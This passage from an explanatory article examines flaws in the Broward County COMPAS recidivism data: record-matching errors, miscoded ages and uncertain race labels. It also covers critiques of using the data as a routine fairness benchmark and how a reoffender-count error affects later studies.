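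The simulation applies only partly to COMPAS. If police miss more offences by white people, and white people are also the lower-risk group, the harm to a model's ranking might be small. But the arrest records leave it uncertain whether white defendants are the lower-risk group. The researchers could also check their models against true outcomes, while an auditor in Broward has only the charges, so errors in the records distort the measured gap as well as the model.

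### Smaller faults, and one county

ProPublica matched people to court records with an error rate of 3.75 percent, which would mean about 270 wrong matches in the file. The result of the calibration test could change if only 20 or 30 outcomes were different, but the wrong matches are probably spread across scores, and many would leave the recorded outcome unchanged.

Barenstein lists other faults:

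- ProPublica left out the last 756 people in its numbered list of defendants, for no clear reason.
- Very few assessments date from June and July 2013.
- The file gives people's ages as of April 2016, so someone assessed in January 2013 appears about three years too old. This matters for any analysis that sorts defendants into age bands.
- A new charge in another state may not appear, and people who died or moved away may count as non-reoffenders.

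Defendants' recorded race is also somewhat uncertain. The sheriff's office recorded it and treated Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity. Bao and colleagues cite a study of criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people designated as Black. This problem is most likely to affect comparisons involving Hispanic defendants.

The missing questionnaire answers on work, education and drugs do not affect the counts of false positives, but without those answers it is unclear why people with similar criminal records scored differently.

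All the data come from people scored in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014. Another county could police differently, use a different norm group or use the separate women's scale that Broward did not, and any of these could change the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their 2026 review that the evidence does not support confident predictions of how risk tools would perform outside the places where researchers tested them. The gaps may be larger or smaller in other counties, although Chouldechova's identity holds everywhere.

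### The warning against routine use

Many papers use the Broward data only to show that a new algorithm works. Bao and colleagues, who include computer scientists and criminal justice researchers, argue that this practice should stop. One of them, Angela Zhou, had used the data in the paper that introduced xAUC.

They first object to treating the recorded outcomes as truth, for the reasons above. They add that the outcome does not match the legal question of whom to detain before trial. American courts accept preventing flight and violent crime as grounds for detention, but the file counts new charges of most kinds, including some that came after the original case closed.

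Bao and colleagues also object to how researchers use the data. Some researchers treat a high-risk prediction as the desirable result because the file codes reoffending as "positive". Reviewers expect comparisons with earlier work, so a flawed experiment can become standard. Authors sometimes add a dataset in the week they have to answer reviewers, which leaves no time to learn how a court works. Bao and colleagues recommend testing general methods on well-designed simulations and working with criminal justice researchers on anything meant to affect real courts.

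The advice has had limited effect. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) repeats the concerns but credits the data with drawing attention to fairness. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but still uses the data, "only as a technical comparison" with an earlier method. This defence is reasonable if readers take the results as facts about the algorithm and not about defendants.

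Some results may be unstable even as facts about algorithms. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, found that individual models trained on the COMPAS data had very different error rates for the same group. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates between groups to 1.8–3 percent. Researchers who train only a few models could therefore report a large gap or improvement that is mostly chance.

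Researchers and teachers still use the records. In *Fairness Week 2*, Bergeron and Hardebolle (2025) based a university exercise in predicting recidivism on COMPAS. Liu and colleagues (2025) and Ferrara and colleagues (2026) used all 7,214 defendants, so their samples include the 998 extra reoffenders. Those extra cases should have little effect on the results of Ferrara and colleagues, who used only scores and ages, or on the AUCs and xAUC gaps that Liu and colleagues reported.

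The error matters more for Tang and colleagues (2026), who compared each group's predictive value with an overall figure of 61 percent that should be about 52. Their finding that the label is less reliable for young white women probably still holds, because the correction lowers predictive values for all groups, but the sizes of the shortfalls need recalculating. Downey's 2025 article for Elements of Data Science examines the gap between women and men with the same score. That gap also appears in the corrected data that Barenstein plotted, though with lower recidivism rates.
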